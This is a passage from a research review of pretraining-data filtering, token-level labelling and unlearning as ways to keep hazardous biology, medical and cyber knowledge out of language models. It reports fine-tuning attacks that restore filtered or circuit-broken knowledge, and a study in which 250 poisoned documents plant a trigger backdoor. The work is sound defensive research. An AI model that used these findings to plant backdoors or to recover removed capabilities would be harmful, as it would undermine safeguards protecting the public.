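For comparison, the researchers attacked unfiltered models protected by circuit breaking, a method similar to unlearning that scrambles a trained model's internal activity on hazardous text. Even fine-tuning on harmless encyclopedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, but it didn't change the filtered models' scores on hazardous questions. Circuit breaking did better than filtering against one attack, which directly altered the models' internal activity during multiple-choice questions.

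A later version of the paper adds an attack that uses the filter's own output. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned models on the 80,000 removed annealing documents with the highest classifier scores. Per token, these documents restored less of the knowledge than WMDP's papers did, especially on the cloze test. The comparison favours the papers, since the test questions came from them, but the result also suggests that a high classifier score is only a rough guide to how much a model learns from a document. The researchers say an attacker with everything the filter removed would probably restore more of the knowledge than one with only the top-scoring documents.

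Filtering may offer only limited protection against fine-tuning. Anyone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can probably run thousands, and the full attack took only about 17 hours on two GPUs. Finding good training material may be harder. The attack used papers that experts had collected, and real weapons knowledge should be more difficult to collect than the fairly harmless knowledge that WMDP uses as a stand-in.

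Filtered models can still use information in the prompt, which is a separate weakness. To measure it, the researchers had Claude write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of forget papers, and put the abstract containing the answer in the prompt. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model stopped it from using the abstract, but no combination of defences worked when the attacker fine-tuned the model and then supplied the abstract.

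### Choosing a classifier without real labelled documents

Chen and colleagues, whose target was wider than biology alone, count six methods for scoring a document's harmfulness, which fall into five types.

| Type | How it scores a document | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned classifier | A small language model, trained on labelled harmful and harmless text, judges the document | Low enough for the whole corpus |
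| Prompted classifier | Claude 3.5 Sonnet compares the document with written rules about harmful content | Too high for the whole corpus |
| Loss comparison | A model exposed to harmful text and an ordinary model both predict the document, and a much better prediction by the exposed model counts as a sign of harm | High, since it also uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Word statistics | A simple classifier looks at words and pairs of words | Far lower than the small language model |
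| List of names | A program measures how densely names from a list of dangerous items occur | Lowest |

The researchers compared these methods on synthetic documents. The harmless documents were Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to ordinary chemistry and biology questions from MMLU. The harmful ones were answers that a version of Claude without the usual refusals gave to questions from WMDP. The researchers left the list of names out of this comparison because it covers only part of the harmful content.

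The prompted classifier did best, with an F1 score of 0.96, followed by the fine-tuned classifier with 0.94. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was too expensive to run on every document, so the researchers used the fine-tuned classifier for the full corpus. They then tried to improve it by adding the list of names and by adding the prompted classifier as a second step.

The list of names did not consistently improve the filter, perhaps because the fine-tuned classifier already caught most of the documents the list would flag. Adding the prompted classifier made the filter so much worse that models trained on the filtered data showed slightly more knowledge of weapons than models trained on unfiltered data.

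The likely problem is that the second step can only clear documents that the first step flagged. If Claude reviews only the documents flagged by the fine-tuned classifier, it can't catch any that the classifier missed. It can return harmless documents to the training data, but any hazardous document it wrongly clears goes back too. As an invented example, suppose the first step catches 94% of hazardous documents. If Claude confirms 96% of those, as it might with synthetic documents, recall is 90%. If it confirms only 60% on real web pages, recall falls to 56%. A classifier that excels on synthetic documents could therefore ruin a working filter. This doesn't explain why the models had slightly more hazardous knowledge than without any filter, which may be due to chance.

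Chen and colleagues suspect a distribution shift, a mismatch between the synthetic and real documents, and the mismatch was large. Every test document was Claude's answer to an exam question, while a training corpus contains many long, messy pages that may mention a dangerous topic only in passing. They also suggest that harm is hard to define in a written prompt, and that a classifier trained on labelled examples can learn distinctions that the rules leave out. The experiment can't separate these explanations. Either way, a 0.02 difference in F1 on synthetic text was a poor basis for predicting which filter would work better on real documents.

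The researchers also read samples of the real documents that their filter had flagged and found that these did contain the kind of information they wanted to remove. This is useful evidence about precision, but like the web pages in the blocklist test, it can't reveal hazardous documents that the filter missed.

For the main experiment, they used the fine-tuned classifier alone and trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered and one on unfiltered data. At the chosen threshold, accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with an uncertainty of 0.4 points on each figure. Since chance is 25%, the advantage over guessing shrank from 8.7 points to 5.8:

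(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7 ≈ 33%

The filtered model kept two thirds of its advantage over guessing. The researchers found no significant loss in general knowledge, natural science, prose, code or mathematics, though the mathematics results varied a lot between thresholds.

O'Brien and colleagues' filters removed 42% to 46% of the advantage over guessing on the full WMDP-Bio test, which includes the questions that are easy to game. That is somewhat more than the 33% here, but the subjects, the models and the amount of data removed all differed. Chen and colleagues' unfiltered model also had little of the relevant knowledge, which left less room for a filter to show an effect. The number of missed documents is unknown in both studies, so it is unclear how much of the remaining advantage comes from them.

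### What developers report

Several leading developers have said they filter their pretraining data for harmful content. O'Brien and colleagues reviewed documents from Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic and found that none gives precise details of what the developer removed, how much it removed or how it checked the result. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the filters used for commercial models work better or worse than those in the two studies.

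In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a successor to Kimi K3 with about 3 trillion parameters. Moonshot had reason to worry about misuse because it planned to let anyone download the parameters. According to NIST, the US standards agency, when British and American government evaluators tested Kimi K3, its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits, which are programs that take advantage of software flaws.

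Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the new model's training data and compared the result with a version trained without the cuts. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports the scores on the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |
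| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |

The cuts raised the share of tasks the model failed from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model kept more than four fifths of the improvement over Kimi K3.

The effect may be small because the filter missed documents, or because the removal came late in training. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, describes the new model as built on the same base as Kimi K3 and changed mostly in the training after pretraining. If Moonshot removed material only from that later training, the model would already have learned about cyberattacks from its original corpus.

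Even a perfect filter might not have lowered the score much further. Exploiting a software flaw relies heavily on ordinary programming skill, which Moonshot was trying to improve at the same time. Any reasonable labeler would mark text that teaches a model to read code and find errors as retain data, but that text also helps with hacking. WMDP-Bio, by contrast, mostly asks for specific facts, and a developer can keep a model from learning many of them by removing the documents that state them.

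## Does it help to label words instead of whole documents?

A filter that works on single tokens could remove a dangerous passage and keep the harmless text around it. Rathi and Radford built one to keep medical knowledge out of language models while preserving their knowledge of biology, and compared it with a document filter for the same purpose.

### Knowledge in fragments

Many web pages contain a small amount of medical text. In Rathi and Radford's corpus of educational web pages, their token classifier found no medical tokens in only about 23% of documents. In 37%, more than a tenth of the tokens were medical. The remaining 40% or so contained a little medical text, and a document filter must either keep or discard each of these documents whole. Document filters also remove non-medical text. Their document classifier flagged 18% of the corpus, but only half of the tokens in those documents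 were medical.

Small fragments matter because models can learn from them, as GPT-2 did from the French phrases mentioned earlier. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) describes how GPT-2 was trained on 8 million web documents. The researchers had removed pages that were not in English, so they were surprised that it could translate some French. A language detector found only 10 megabytes of French in the 40 gigabytes of text, or one part in 4,000. The French often appeared next to its translation, as when a writer quotes a French saying and then explains it.

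GPT-2 learned from the fragments to read a little French but could hardly write it. The researchers put some example translations in the prompt and scored its output on BLEU, a scale from 0 to 100 that measures overlap with human translations. GPT-2 scored 11.5 from French into English, better than several earlier systems that had learned to translate without paired sentences, though the best of those reached 33.5. It scored only 5 from English into French, slightly worse than replacing each word using a bilingual word list.

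Models also learn more from some tokens than from others, even within documents on a dangerous subject. In *Bergson*, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned one of O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models on 130 million tokens, 85% of them from WMDP's forget papers. They then worked backwards through the training run to estimate how much each token had helped the model answer WMDP's biology questions. Retraining without the most helpful 10% of tokens raised the loss on those questions by 0.062, while dropping a random 10% raised it by 0.003. This result probably overstates how well the method works, because the researchers had chosen the tokens for their effect on the same benchmark.

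### From a model's features to token labels

Nobody can label millions of words by hand, so Rathi and Radford used a sparse autoencoder. A language model represents each token it reads as a long list of numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite this list as a combination of features and then to rebuild the list from them. It can choose from thousands of features but may use only a few at a time, and as a result many features come to stand for a recognisable subject. Rathi and Radford took a published sparse autoencoder with about 16,000 features, made for Gemma 2 9B, a Google model with 9 billion parameters. The labelling had three steps:

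1. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a description of each feature, and Claude Sonnet 4 sorted the descriptions into medical and non-medical. After the researchers dropped features with unreliable descriptions, 600 medical ones remained.
2. A token counted as medical if at least two of these features were unusually active on it, meaning four standard deviations or more above their average.
3. A token next to a medical one also counted if at least one medical feature was active on it at all. The program repeated this step until no more tokens joined.

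The second step requires two features because a single feature, such as one for health in general, may also respond to ordinary biochemistry. The third step expands keywords into passages. In "insert the catheter", for example, only "catheter" might pass the strict test, and the looser test can then add the other two words. Rathi and Radford chose the cut-offs mostly by looking at examples, and they describe the remaining errors as systematic.

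Running a 9-billion-parameter model over a whole pretraining corpus would take too much compute. Rathi and Radford therefore labelled a sample of 128,000 documents, about three quarters of them academic papers, and trained a small classifier on 8.2 million tokens from it. The classifier needs the text both before and after each word, because the words that show whether "virus" belongs to medicine or to computer security may come later in the sentence. Ordinary language models process text only from left to right, so they trained two small ones, one for each direction, and fitted a linear probe to their combined internal activity. A linear probe is a very simple classifier that multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results.

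| Model under the probe | Parameters | F1 on web pages |
|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT-Large | 395 million | 0.812 |
| Small model of a similar type, trained on educational web pages | 65 million | 0.834 |
| Pair of one-directional models | 61 million each | 0.880 |
| Larger pair | 113 million each | 0.885 |
| Largest pair | 224 million each | 0.894 |

ModernBERT-Large, which O'Brien and colleagues used for their document filter, did worst, even though the first pair of models has less than a third as many parameters. Rathi and Radford filtered the corpus with each classifier, removing 20% of the tokens each time. The more accurate classifiers generally made better filters.

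The F1 score of 0.894 measures agreement with the sparse autoencoder's labels, not with a doctor's. If the autoencoder has no feature for some branch of medicine, the probe may learn to miss that branch too, and the score won't show it. The probe may also be right in some of the cases where it disagrees with the label. The document classifier reached 0.941, but against labels from Claude Sonnet 4, so the two scores aren't comparable.

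### Masking and replacing

A developer can handle a flagged token in two ways. Loss masking keeps the token in the text but drops it from the loss, so the model processes it as context but isn't trained to predict it. Replacement, which Rathi and Radford call removal, drops the token from the loss and also swaps it for a placeholder.

Suppose "inserted the catheter" is flagged in the sentence "The nurse inserted the catheter and opened the window". Under masking, the model can still use these three words to predict what comes next. This keeps the sentence coherent, but the model may gradually learn what medical words mean from the harmless words around them. Under replacement, the model sees three placeholders instead, so it learns nothing about catheters but has to learn from an incomplete sentence.

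### What the filtered models lost

Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. To compare token filtering with document filtering, they varied the threshold of each filter so that it removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens, and trained a 521-million-parameter model on each version of the corpus. When two models had the same loss on papers about medicine, the subject the filters targeted, the one with token filtering had the lower loss on biology papers, so token filtering did less damage to the neighbouring subject.

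They also estimated how much training compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss on medical text as the filtered models. At 1.8 billion parameters, it would need about a thirtieth of the compute used to train the document-filtered model, and about a seven-thousandth of that used to train the model with token replacement. Both gaps grew with model size, so filtering became more effective as models got larger over this range.

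The figure of 7,000 is less certain than the 30. Rathi and Radford gave larger models proportionally more text, so training compute grows roughly with the square of model size, and the largest model took about 900 times as much as the smallest. An unfiltered model trained with a seven-thousandth of the largest model's compute would be smaller than any in the series, so the estimate seems to depend on extending a trend line past the last measured point.

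Loss is also a lenient test of this method, because a model that was never trained to predict medical words will rate them as improbable even if it has learned some of their meaning. The test papers were biased too. The researchers used the autoencoder method to remove non-medical tokens from them, so medical words that the labels miss would hardly affect the result.

For these reasons, the question-answering results matter more. After further training on multiple-choice questions, the filtered 1.8-billion-parameter models scored at about chance level on an Indian and an American medical exam. Token filtering lowered the American exam score and a broader medical score more than document filtering did. It lowered biology scores slightly and did not measurably lower scores in subjects less related to medicine.

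The difference was clearer when the models answered health questions in their own words. Claude Sonnet 4 judged the answers. The token-filtered models gave a tenth as many correct answers as the unfiltered model by one figure in the paper, and as few as a twentieth as many by another. Asked how adults get botulism, the unfiltered model described contaminated food. The document-filtered model also mentioned food but named the wrong bacteria, and the model trained with masking gave bullying and social media as causes.

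Token filtering was also harder to undo. Compared with document filtering, masking took about twice as much fine-tuning to return to an unfiltered model's medical loss, and replacement took almost nine times as much. Glarou and Jaggi repeated the comparison with models of about a billion parameters and found a smaller advantage for token filtering. The table shows the change in loss relative to an unfiltered model and the amount of medical text needed to undo the filtering.

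| | Document filtering | Token replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on answers to medical questions | +1.27 | +3.04 |
| Loss on answers to biology questions | +0.44 | +1.01 |
| Loss on answers to general questions | +0.03 | +0.12 |
| Tokens of medical text needed | 100,000 | 230,000 |

Token replacement hurt the model's performance on medicine about 2.4 times as much as document filtering did, but it also hurt biology about 2.3 times as much, so on these figures it was stronger but not more selective. This doesn't refute Rathi and Radford's result, because Glarou and Jaggi didn't compare the filters at equal medical loss. A document filter strict enough to match token replacement's +3.04 in medical loss might have harmed biology more than token replacement did. The two groups also used different optimizers (the rule that turns gradients into parameter updates), and Glarou and Jaggi required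 three active features to label a token as medical, while Rathi and Radford required two.

Finer labels don't help every method. Glarou and Jaggi's method regularly trains the model against medical documents during pretraining. In small models, restricting this to the medical tokens in those documents reduced the damage to biology, but it also made the medical knowledge easier to restore. Restoring it took 2.4 to 2.9 times as much fine-tuning as after plain document filtering, compared with about 3 times when they used the whole documents. They had picked the most medical documents in the corpus, where about 71% of tokens were medical, so there was little harmless text to exclude. They suggest that errors in the token labels may explain the weaker protection.

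### Refusals and timing

A developer who filters out dangerous knowledge will usually still want the model to refuse questions about it. Some earlier work on toxic text found that models trained on less of it were harder to teach to respond to it properly. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. The model with token replacement refused new health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, and rarely refused ordinary ones. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions.

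They think the token-filtered model had an easier task, since it only had to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. The same effect may make it difficult to train such a model to discuss one medical topic and refuse another. Small models with token filtering were much worse than unfiltered ones at telling neurology from infectious disease.

Filtering also works better when it starts early. When Rathi and Radford trained a model on unfiltered data for the first 40% of pretraining and only then began masking, the filter was about ten times less effective. A developer who cleans only the data for the last stages of training should expect much weaker results than one who filters from the start.

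### Token labels from document labels

The autoencoder method needs a model with suitable features, which may not exist for a specialised danger. Experts can still label documents, as they did for WMDP, and a language model can label sentences. Rathi and Radford tested whether such coarse labels are enough. They had Claude Sonnet 4 label whole documents or single sentences as medical or not, gave each token the label of its document or sentence, and trained token classifiers on these labels.

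Many of the labels that tokens inherit from their documents are wrong, because about half the tokens in a medical document aren't medical. Classifiers trained on these labels still did only slightly worse than one trained on token labels when the researchers compared them all with the autoencoder's labels. Using these classifiers to filter training text for language models of up to 521 million parameters also gave only slightly less protection, although the gap grew with model size.

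Most of these errors probably average out. A phrase like "in the last few years" carries the medical label in some documents and the harmless label in many others, while "catheter" appears almost entirely in medical ones. Averaging works less well for harmless words that appear mainly in medical documents, such as "waiting room", because they have few harmless labels to offset the medical ones.

This is one of the paper's more useful results for developers, because it means that a collection of expert-sorted documents, like the one used for O'Brien and colleagues' filter, could be enough to train a token filter.

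### Learning from a weaker labeller

Labels can also be poor because the labeller makes mistakes. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) studied what happens when a strong model is trained on a weaker model's labels. The strong model could learn to copy the weaker model's mistakes. But if it already has a good internal representation of the task, the labels may only need to indicate the right concept, and the strong model's answers can then differ from the weaker model's where those are wrong.

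Rathi and Radford tried this with classifiers. The teacher was a probe on a pair of 13-million-parameter models of the same design. It was trained on up to half of the labelled data and then labelled the other half. The student, a probe on the 224-million-parameter pair, was trained only on the teacher's labels. They ran the experiment once with token labels and once with document labels, and scored both probes against the original labels.

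The student beat its teacher at token level but was consistently worse at document level. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but the amount of data may contribute. Each document supplies one label for a document classifier and often hundreds for a token classifier. A probe with many weights can fit the teacher's individual mistakes when it has few examples, but with millions it has to learn a general pattern. The researchers measured only these classifiers' accuracy and did not train language models on the filtered text.

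Later work on weak-to-strong generalization fits this account. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives limits on the student's error that depend mainly on the quality of the teacher and how the student is trained. The teacher needs to be fairly accurate, with confidence scores that match how often it is right, and the student must stop training before it starts to fit the teacher's errors. *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis* (2025) attributes the student's gains to pseudo-label correction, in which the student overrules wrong labels, and coverage expansion, in which it extends what it has learned to examples the labels didn't cover.

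A filter needs both, but coverage expansion matters more for kinds of text that nobody labelled, such as the hazardous forum posts described earlier. Rathi and Radford's experiment provides little evidence about such gaps. Their teacher was a small model trained on a fair sample of every kind of document, so its errors probably came from limited ability and fell mostly on difficult tokens. A teacher that had never been trained on a medical forum post could be confidently wrong about all of them.

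### When no abler labeller exists

Rathi and Radford got their labels from Gemma 2 9B and two Claude models, all far more capable than the models being trained. They warn that such a gap will be harder to find as models grow. A leading developer's next model is supposed to be more capable than anything that could label its training data. Rathi and Radford do not settle how capable a labeller has to be relative to the model in training.

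The weak-to-strong result doesn't show that a developer can do without good labels at the start. The 13-million-parameter teacher was much weaker than its student, but it had learned from the labels of a more capable labeller, the autoencoder. The experiment does show that developers can still get a good classifier when the model at one intermediate labelling step is weak.

How much this matters depends on what the labels have to capture. Topic labels should be feasible even when the labeller is weaker than the model being trained, because recognising a subject is much easier than mastering it. A model that couldn't plan a laboratory procedure can still recognise a paragraph that describes one, so last year's model could probably label most text about virology for this year's model.

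However, a token's topic is only a proxy for what a developer wants to remove. Rathi and Radford point out that their classifier detects tokens about medicine, while the goal is to find any token that makes a model better at medicine. Some of those tokens may come from other subjects, and a labeller could recognise them only if it understood what the new model will be able to do with them. A shortage of more capable labellers would matter most for these tokens.

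They suggest filtering by measured influence instead, which wouldn't rely on a labeller's understanding. Quirke and colleagues tried a small version of this, but they first had to train a model on the hazardous papers, and their experiment covered far less text than a pretraining corpus. A developer could measure influence on a sample and train a classifier that takes little compute to run to predict it, much as Rathi and Radford did with the autoencoder's labels. The classifier would have to recognise influential text on subjects missing from the sample.

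## How much harm does a small share of missed data do?

In the earlier example, a filter with 98% recall left 80,000 hazardous documents in the corpus, about 0.02% of what remained. Whether that is enough to teach a model something dangerous depends on how often a model must see a fact or skill to learn it, and on whether larger models need to see it less often.

### Making a good filter worse

Rathi and Radford took the verdicts of their best token classifier, flipped a chosen share of them at random, and trained models of up to 521 million parameters on the filtered text. The classifier already disagreed with the autoencoder's labels on 11% of tokens, so its accuracy a was 0.89. If each verdict flips with probability r, a token can end up with the right verdict because a right one stayed or because a wrong one flipped. The error rate is whatever is left:

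error = 1 − a(1 − r) − r(1 − a)

With r = 0.1, the error rate is about 19%. Right verdicts that stay unchanged account for 0.89 × 0.9 = 0.801 of the tokens, and wrong verdicts that flip to right account for 0.1 × 0.11 = 0.011, which leaves 1 − 0.801 − 0.011 = 0.188 with wrong verdicts. With r = 0.5, the error rate reaches 50%, and the filter removes tokens at random.

The first extra errors made filtering much less effective, while later ones did progressively less damage. Rathi and Radford measured this with the compute slowdown, which is the training compute of a filtered model divided by the compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same medical loss. The slowdown followed a power law, so each doubling of the error rate divides it by roughly the same factor. Raising the error rate from 11% to 22% requires flipping 14% of verdicts, while raising it from 22% to 44% requires flipping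 another 28% for about the same proportional loss of protection.

The amount of medical text that gets through the filter probably explains much of this. If the classifier is equally accurate on medical and other tokens, flipping 10% of its verdicts raises the missed share of medical tokens from 11% to 19%, so the model trains on about 70% more medical text. When a filter already misses a third of the medical tokens, flipping another 10% of the verdicts adds only about a quarter more medical text.

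The experiment starts at an error rate of 11%, so it doesn't show how much a better classifier would help. If the curve keeps its shape below that point, small improvements to an already good classifier would help a lot. The flips were also random, so the missed tokens were scattered across every part of medicine, whereas a real filter may miss most of the corpus's content on one topic.

### Flagging more than necessary

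Rathi and Radford's remedy for a poor classifier is to lower its threshold until it flags far more text than it should. This removes nearly all the forget data and much of the retain data, but a large enough model can still learn the retained subjects from what is left.

Suppose the developer of the 400-million-document corpus lowers the filter's threshold until it catches 99.9% of hazardous documents but also flags half of the harmless ones. The number of missed documents falls from 80,000 to 4,000, and the number of harmless documents kept falls from 366 million to 198 million.

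To test the idea, Rathi and Radford trained models of increasing size at several filtering thresholds. In large enough models, heavier filtering gave a better combination of high medical loss and low loss on other text. But it also made models worse in all areas, so a developer would have to use more compute to reach the same general ability.

This test used the best classifier, so it doesn't directly show that lowering the threshold works with a bad one. A lower threshold helps only if the hazardous documents that the classifier misses still score higher than most harmless ones. If the classifier gives hazardous slang the same scores as ordinary chat, the developer can't catch the slang without throwing out most of the chat.

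Discarding half the corpus also hurts more when text is scarce. A developer could train on the remaining text several times, but *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) cites earlier work that found diminishing returns after about four passes.

This remedy works because large models can learn a subject from less text, but the same ability would help them learn from the hazardous text that the filter misses.

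### Does filtering work better on larger models?

Several studies have found that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models grows with model size. Rathi and Radford found this even though their filter made errors on about 11% of tokens. Roland and colleagues found it on virology text in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. They kept the data on dangerous subjects at 1% of the size of the general dataset.

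*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern outside ordinary text. Protein language models learn from sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, much as chatbots learn from words. The researchers removed viral proteins from the training data and tested how well models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters ranked the effects of mutations. They scored the rankings by their correlation with laboratory measurements, where 1 is a perfect match.

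On viral proteins, the unfiltered model's score rose by 0.196 between the smallest and largest sizes, while the filtered model's rose by only 0.071. On other proteins, both scores rose by about 0.23. Filtering therefore lowered the viral-protein score much more for the largest model than for the smallest, but the largest filtered model was still better at viral proteins than the smallest filtered model.

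The gap can therefore grow even while the filtered model keeps improving, if the unfiltered model improves faster. Roland and colleagues note this caveat about their own result, since their larger models were still better at the forgotten subjects in absolute terms than their smaller ones.

Dividing a filtered model's training compute by its slowdown gives the compute of an unfiltered model with the same medical loss. Rathi and Radford's largest model used about 900 times as much compute as their smallest, and document filtering slowed it down by a factor of about 30. The filtered model therefore had the same medical loss as an unfiltered model trained with 900 / 30 = 30 times the smallest model's compute. Since compute grows with the square of model size in this series, that unfiltered model would have about 330 million parameters. The medical knowledge of filtered models keeps growing with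 scale as long as the slowdown grows more slowly than the compute.

Token replacement did far better in this respect. Its estimated slowdown was 7,000-fold, and the largest model trained with it predicted medical text worse than the smallest unfiltered model.

The relative figure measures how much a filter achieves compared with no filter. The absolute level matters more for deciding whether a model is safe to release, because someone planning an attack needs a certain amount of help, regardless of how much more an unfiltered model would have given.

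Filtered models also improve with size for reasons other than missed data. Maiwald and colleagues' filter removed every sequence annotated as viral but kept similar proteins from other organisms, and much of the gain probably came from those proteins. Better labels would do little to stop models from learning from them.

### Evidence that larger models get more from leftovers

Shilov and colleagues make the opposite argument about scale, that larger models learn from fewer examples, so even a small amount of mislabelled text could give them a dangerous ability. *Octen-WebGR* (2026) provides evidence for the premise. It compared how well five models, from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters, learned to identify which web page answers a query. When every model saw each query-page pair equally often, the larger ones learned more each time.

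An older study of translation comes closer to the question of missed data. In *Searching for Needles in a Haystack* (2023), researchers at Google trained small versions of PaLM, a language model, after removing text in languages other than English from the training data, one category at a time, and replacing it to keep the total amount of data the same. The table shows BLEU scores for translation quality into English from languages with plenty of training text, with no examples in the prompt.

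| Training data | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 12.5 | 24.0 |
| No translated passages | 5.1 | 22.2 |
| No text mixing two languages | 3.9 | 22.4 |
| English only | 1.1 | 17.3 |

Restricting the data to English lowered the small model's score by more than 90% but the large model's by only 28%. The "English only" data still contained some foreign text because the language-identification software made mistakes. The researchers suggest that the larger model made better use of this text, or of similarities between languages, since it could translate only from languages written in the Latin alphabet.

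This result goes against the trend in the medical and virology studies, but translation may be an unusually favourable case for the large model. It was already good at English, and French or Spanish words often resemble English ones. Medicine involves many facts that can't be inferred from related text. The researchers also gave both model sizes the same amount of data, whereas Rathi and Radford gave larger models more.

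Fine-tuning experiments also measure how much forget data a filtered model needs to recover, and their results are mixed on whether larger models need more. For Glarou and Jaggi's document-filtered models, the medical text needed to match an unfiltered model of the same size fell from 130,000 tokens at 113 million parameters to 100,000 at about a billion, even though the larger unfiltered model was stronger. Maiwald and colleagues found that larger protein models needed more compute to recover and, on their language-modelling test, a larger share of the original number of training tokens. Even so, the most expensive recovery cost only about $47 to $79.

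These amounts aren't estimates of how many missed tokens would make a filter ineffective. An attacker trains on concentrated, relevant text after pretraining and chooses the best settings, while missed documents are scattered among billions of harmless ones.

### How 250 documents can plant a backdoor

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how poisoned documents scattered through pretraining data affect a model. They planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document consisted of ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. A successfully poisoned model writes gibberish after the trigger and behaves normally otherwise.

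The researchers trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, mixing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data at random. They trained every size on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the larger models saw far more clean text. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount. At every size, the attack succeeded with 250 documents but failed with 100. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

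The share of poisoned data therefore mattered much less than the number of poisoned documents. Souly and colleagues had expected extra clean text might dilute the poison, but larger models also learn from fewer examples, and the two effects seem to roughly cancel. They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to obey harmful requests containing a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

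If hazardous knowledge behaved like this, the 80,000 missed documents would be 320 times the number needed. But all 250 documents train the same simple response to a trigger phrase, whereas hazardous documents contain thousands of different facts, many of which appear in only a few places. The trigger phrase also doesn't appear in clean text, so nothing else in the corpus trains the model to respond to it differently. And producing gibberish requires no understanding, while planning a laboratory procedure requires combining many facts.

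Souly and colleagues note that they tested only a small range of backdoors and that more complex behaviours may need more data. Backdoors are also extremely narrow behaviours, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that filtering seems to work better against broad fields of knowledge than against narrow behaviours.

Some of what a model learns from missed documents may also fade with further training. In a separate experiment, Souly and colleagues taught a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German after a trigger, then continued training it on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. The backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the poison into the data.

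### How often a model must see a fact

Models usually need many repetitions to learn an ordinary fact. In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026), researchers inserted invented facts into the training data of 360-million-parameter models. Accuracy on questions about them rose quickly over the first 300 exposures and levelled off at around 1,000. The poisoning study's 250 documents fall within the range where accuracy rose quickly, but each invented fact needed its own exposures.

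A small model can fail to learn a large set of facts even after seeing each one thousands of times. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed 320,000 invented biographies into web text. When biographies made up 20% of the data, a 70-million-parameter model recalled almost none of the details after seeing each biography about 3,000 times. Accuracy began to climb once biographies exceeded roughly 30% of the data.

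They explain this by limited capacity. A model lowers its loss most by storing whatever helps it predict the most text, so a rare fact has to compete with common patterns in web pages. Below some threshold frequency, storing the fact isn't worth the space. As a model grows, it runs out of more useful things to store, and the threshold falls:

threshold frequency ∝ 1 / M^(α + 1)

M is the model's capacity, which grows with its number of parameters, and α describes how quickly loss on web text falls as models grow. Gu and colleagues measured an exponent of about 1.15 in an experiment with biographies of varying frequency. They found a similar trend in published models from three developers, using Wikipedia page views as a rough guide to how often facts appear in training data.

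The exponent suggests why the number of documents might stay nearly constant. For a model ten times larger, the required frequency is about 14 times lower, since 10^1.15 ≈ 14. If the model also trains on ten times as much text, the number of times the fact must appear is multiplied by 10/14, or about 0.7. This is a rough guide, because the theory assumes fully trained models and the experiments used invented biographies.

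A filter with fixed recall becomes less effective as corpora and models grow. Suppose a corpus mentions a dangerous fact 5,000 times, the filter catches 98% of the mentions, and a small model needs 300 to learn the fact. The filter misses 100 mentions, which is too few for the model to learn it. If the corpus and the model were both ten times larger, the filter would miss 1,000 mentions and the model would need only about 210. To keep the number of missed mentions at 100, the developer would have to raise recall from 98% to 99.8%.

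These invented figures show how both sides of the scale dispute could be right. Filtering can put a large model further behind its unfiltered counterpart than it puts a small one, while the large model still learns facts from the missed data that the small one would not. Rathi and Radford themselves say that filtering might work better with scale up to a point and then worse, once models can learn a dangerous skill from a few surviving samples. They call for tests on models with more than 7 billion parameters.

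### Scattered and concentrated misses

Because of the threshold, the same amount of missed text can also do very different amounts of harm. Gu and colleagues trained 410-million-parameter models on web text mixed with 1.28 million biographies, and the models recalled almost nothing from the biographies. When the researchers kept only half of the biographies but let them fill the same share of the training data, each one appeared twice as often. Accuracy rose to 37% across all 1.28 million biographies, including those they had dropped. When they kept 62.5% of the biographies instead, accuracy was almost zero.

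If a filter with 98% recall makes random errors, every dangerous fact keeps about a fiftieth of its mentions, and many facts may fall below the threshold. But a filter with the same recall that consistently misses lecture transcripts leaves facts found mostly in lectures at nearly their full frequency, so the model could learn them almost as well as from unfiltered data.

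## Does unlearning a labelled sample also remove the unlabelled rest?

Unlearning can work with less complete labels than filtering, which has to find nearly every hazardous document. The developer collects a forget set, a sample of text on the dangerous subject, and uses it to damage what a finished model knows. If the damage spreads to everything else the model has learned about the subject, the developer doesn't have to find the other documents.

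### How RMU works

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced RMU together with the questions that O'Brien and colleagues later used to test their filters. The method changes activations, the lists of numbers that each layer of a network passes to the next. It uses two copies of the model, one frozen and one that training updates:

1. Pick a random direction u and keep it fixed.
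2. Run forget text through the updated copy and measure how far its activations at one chosen layer are from c × u, where c sets the size of the target.
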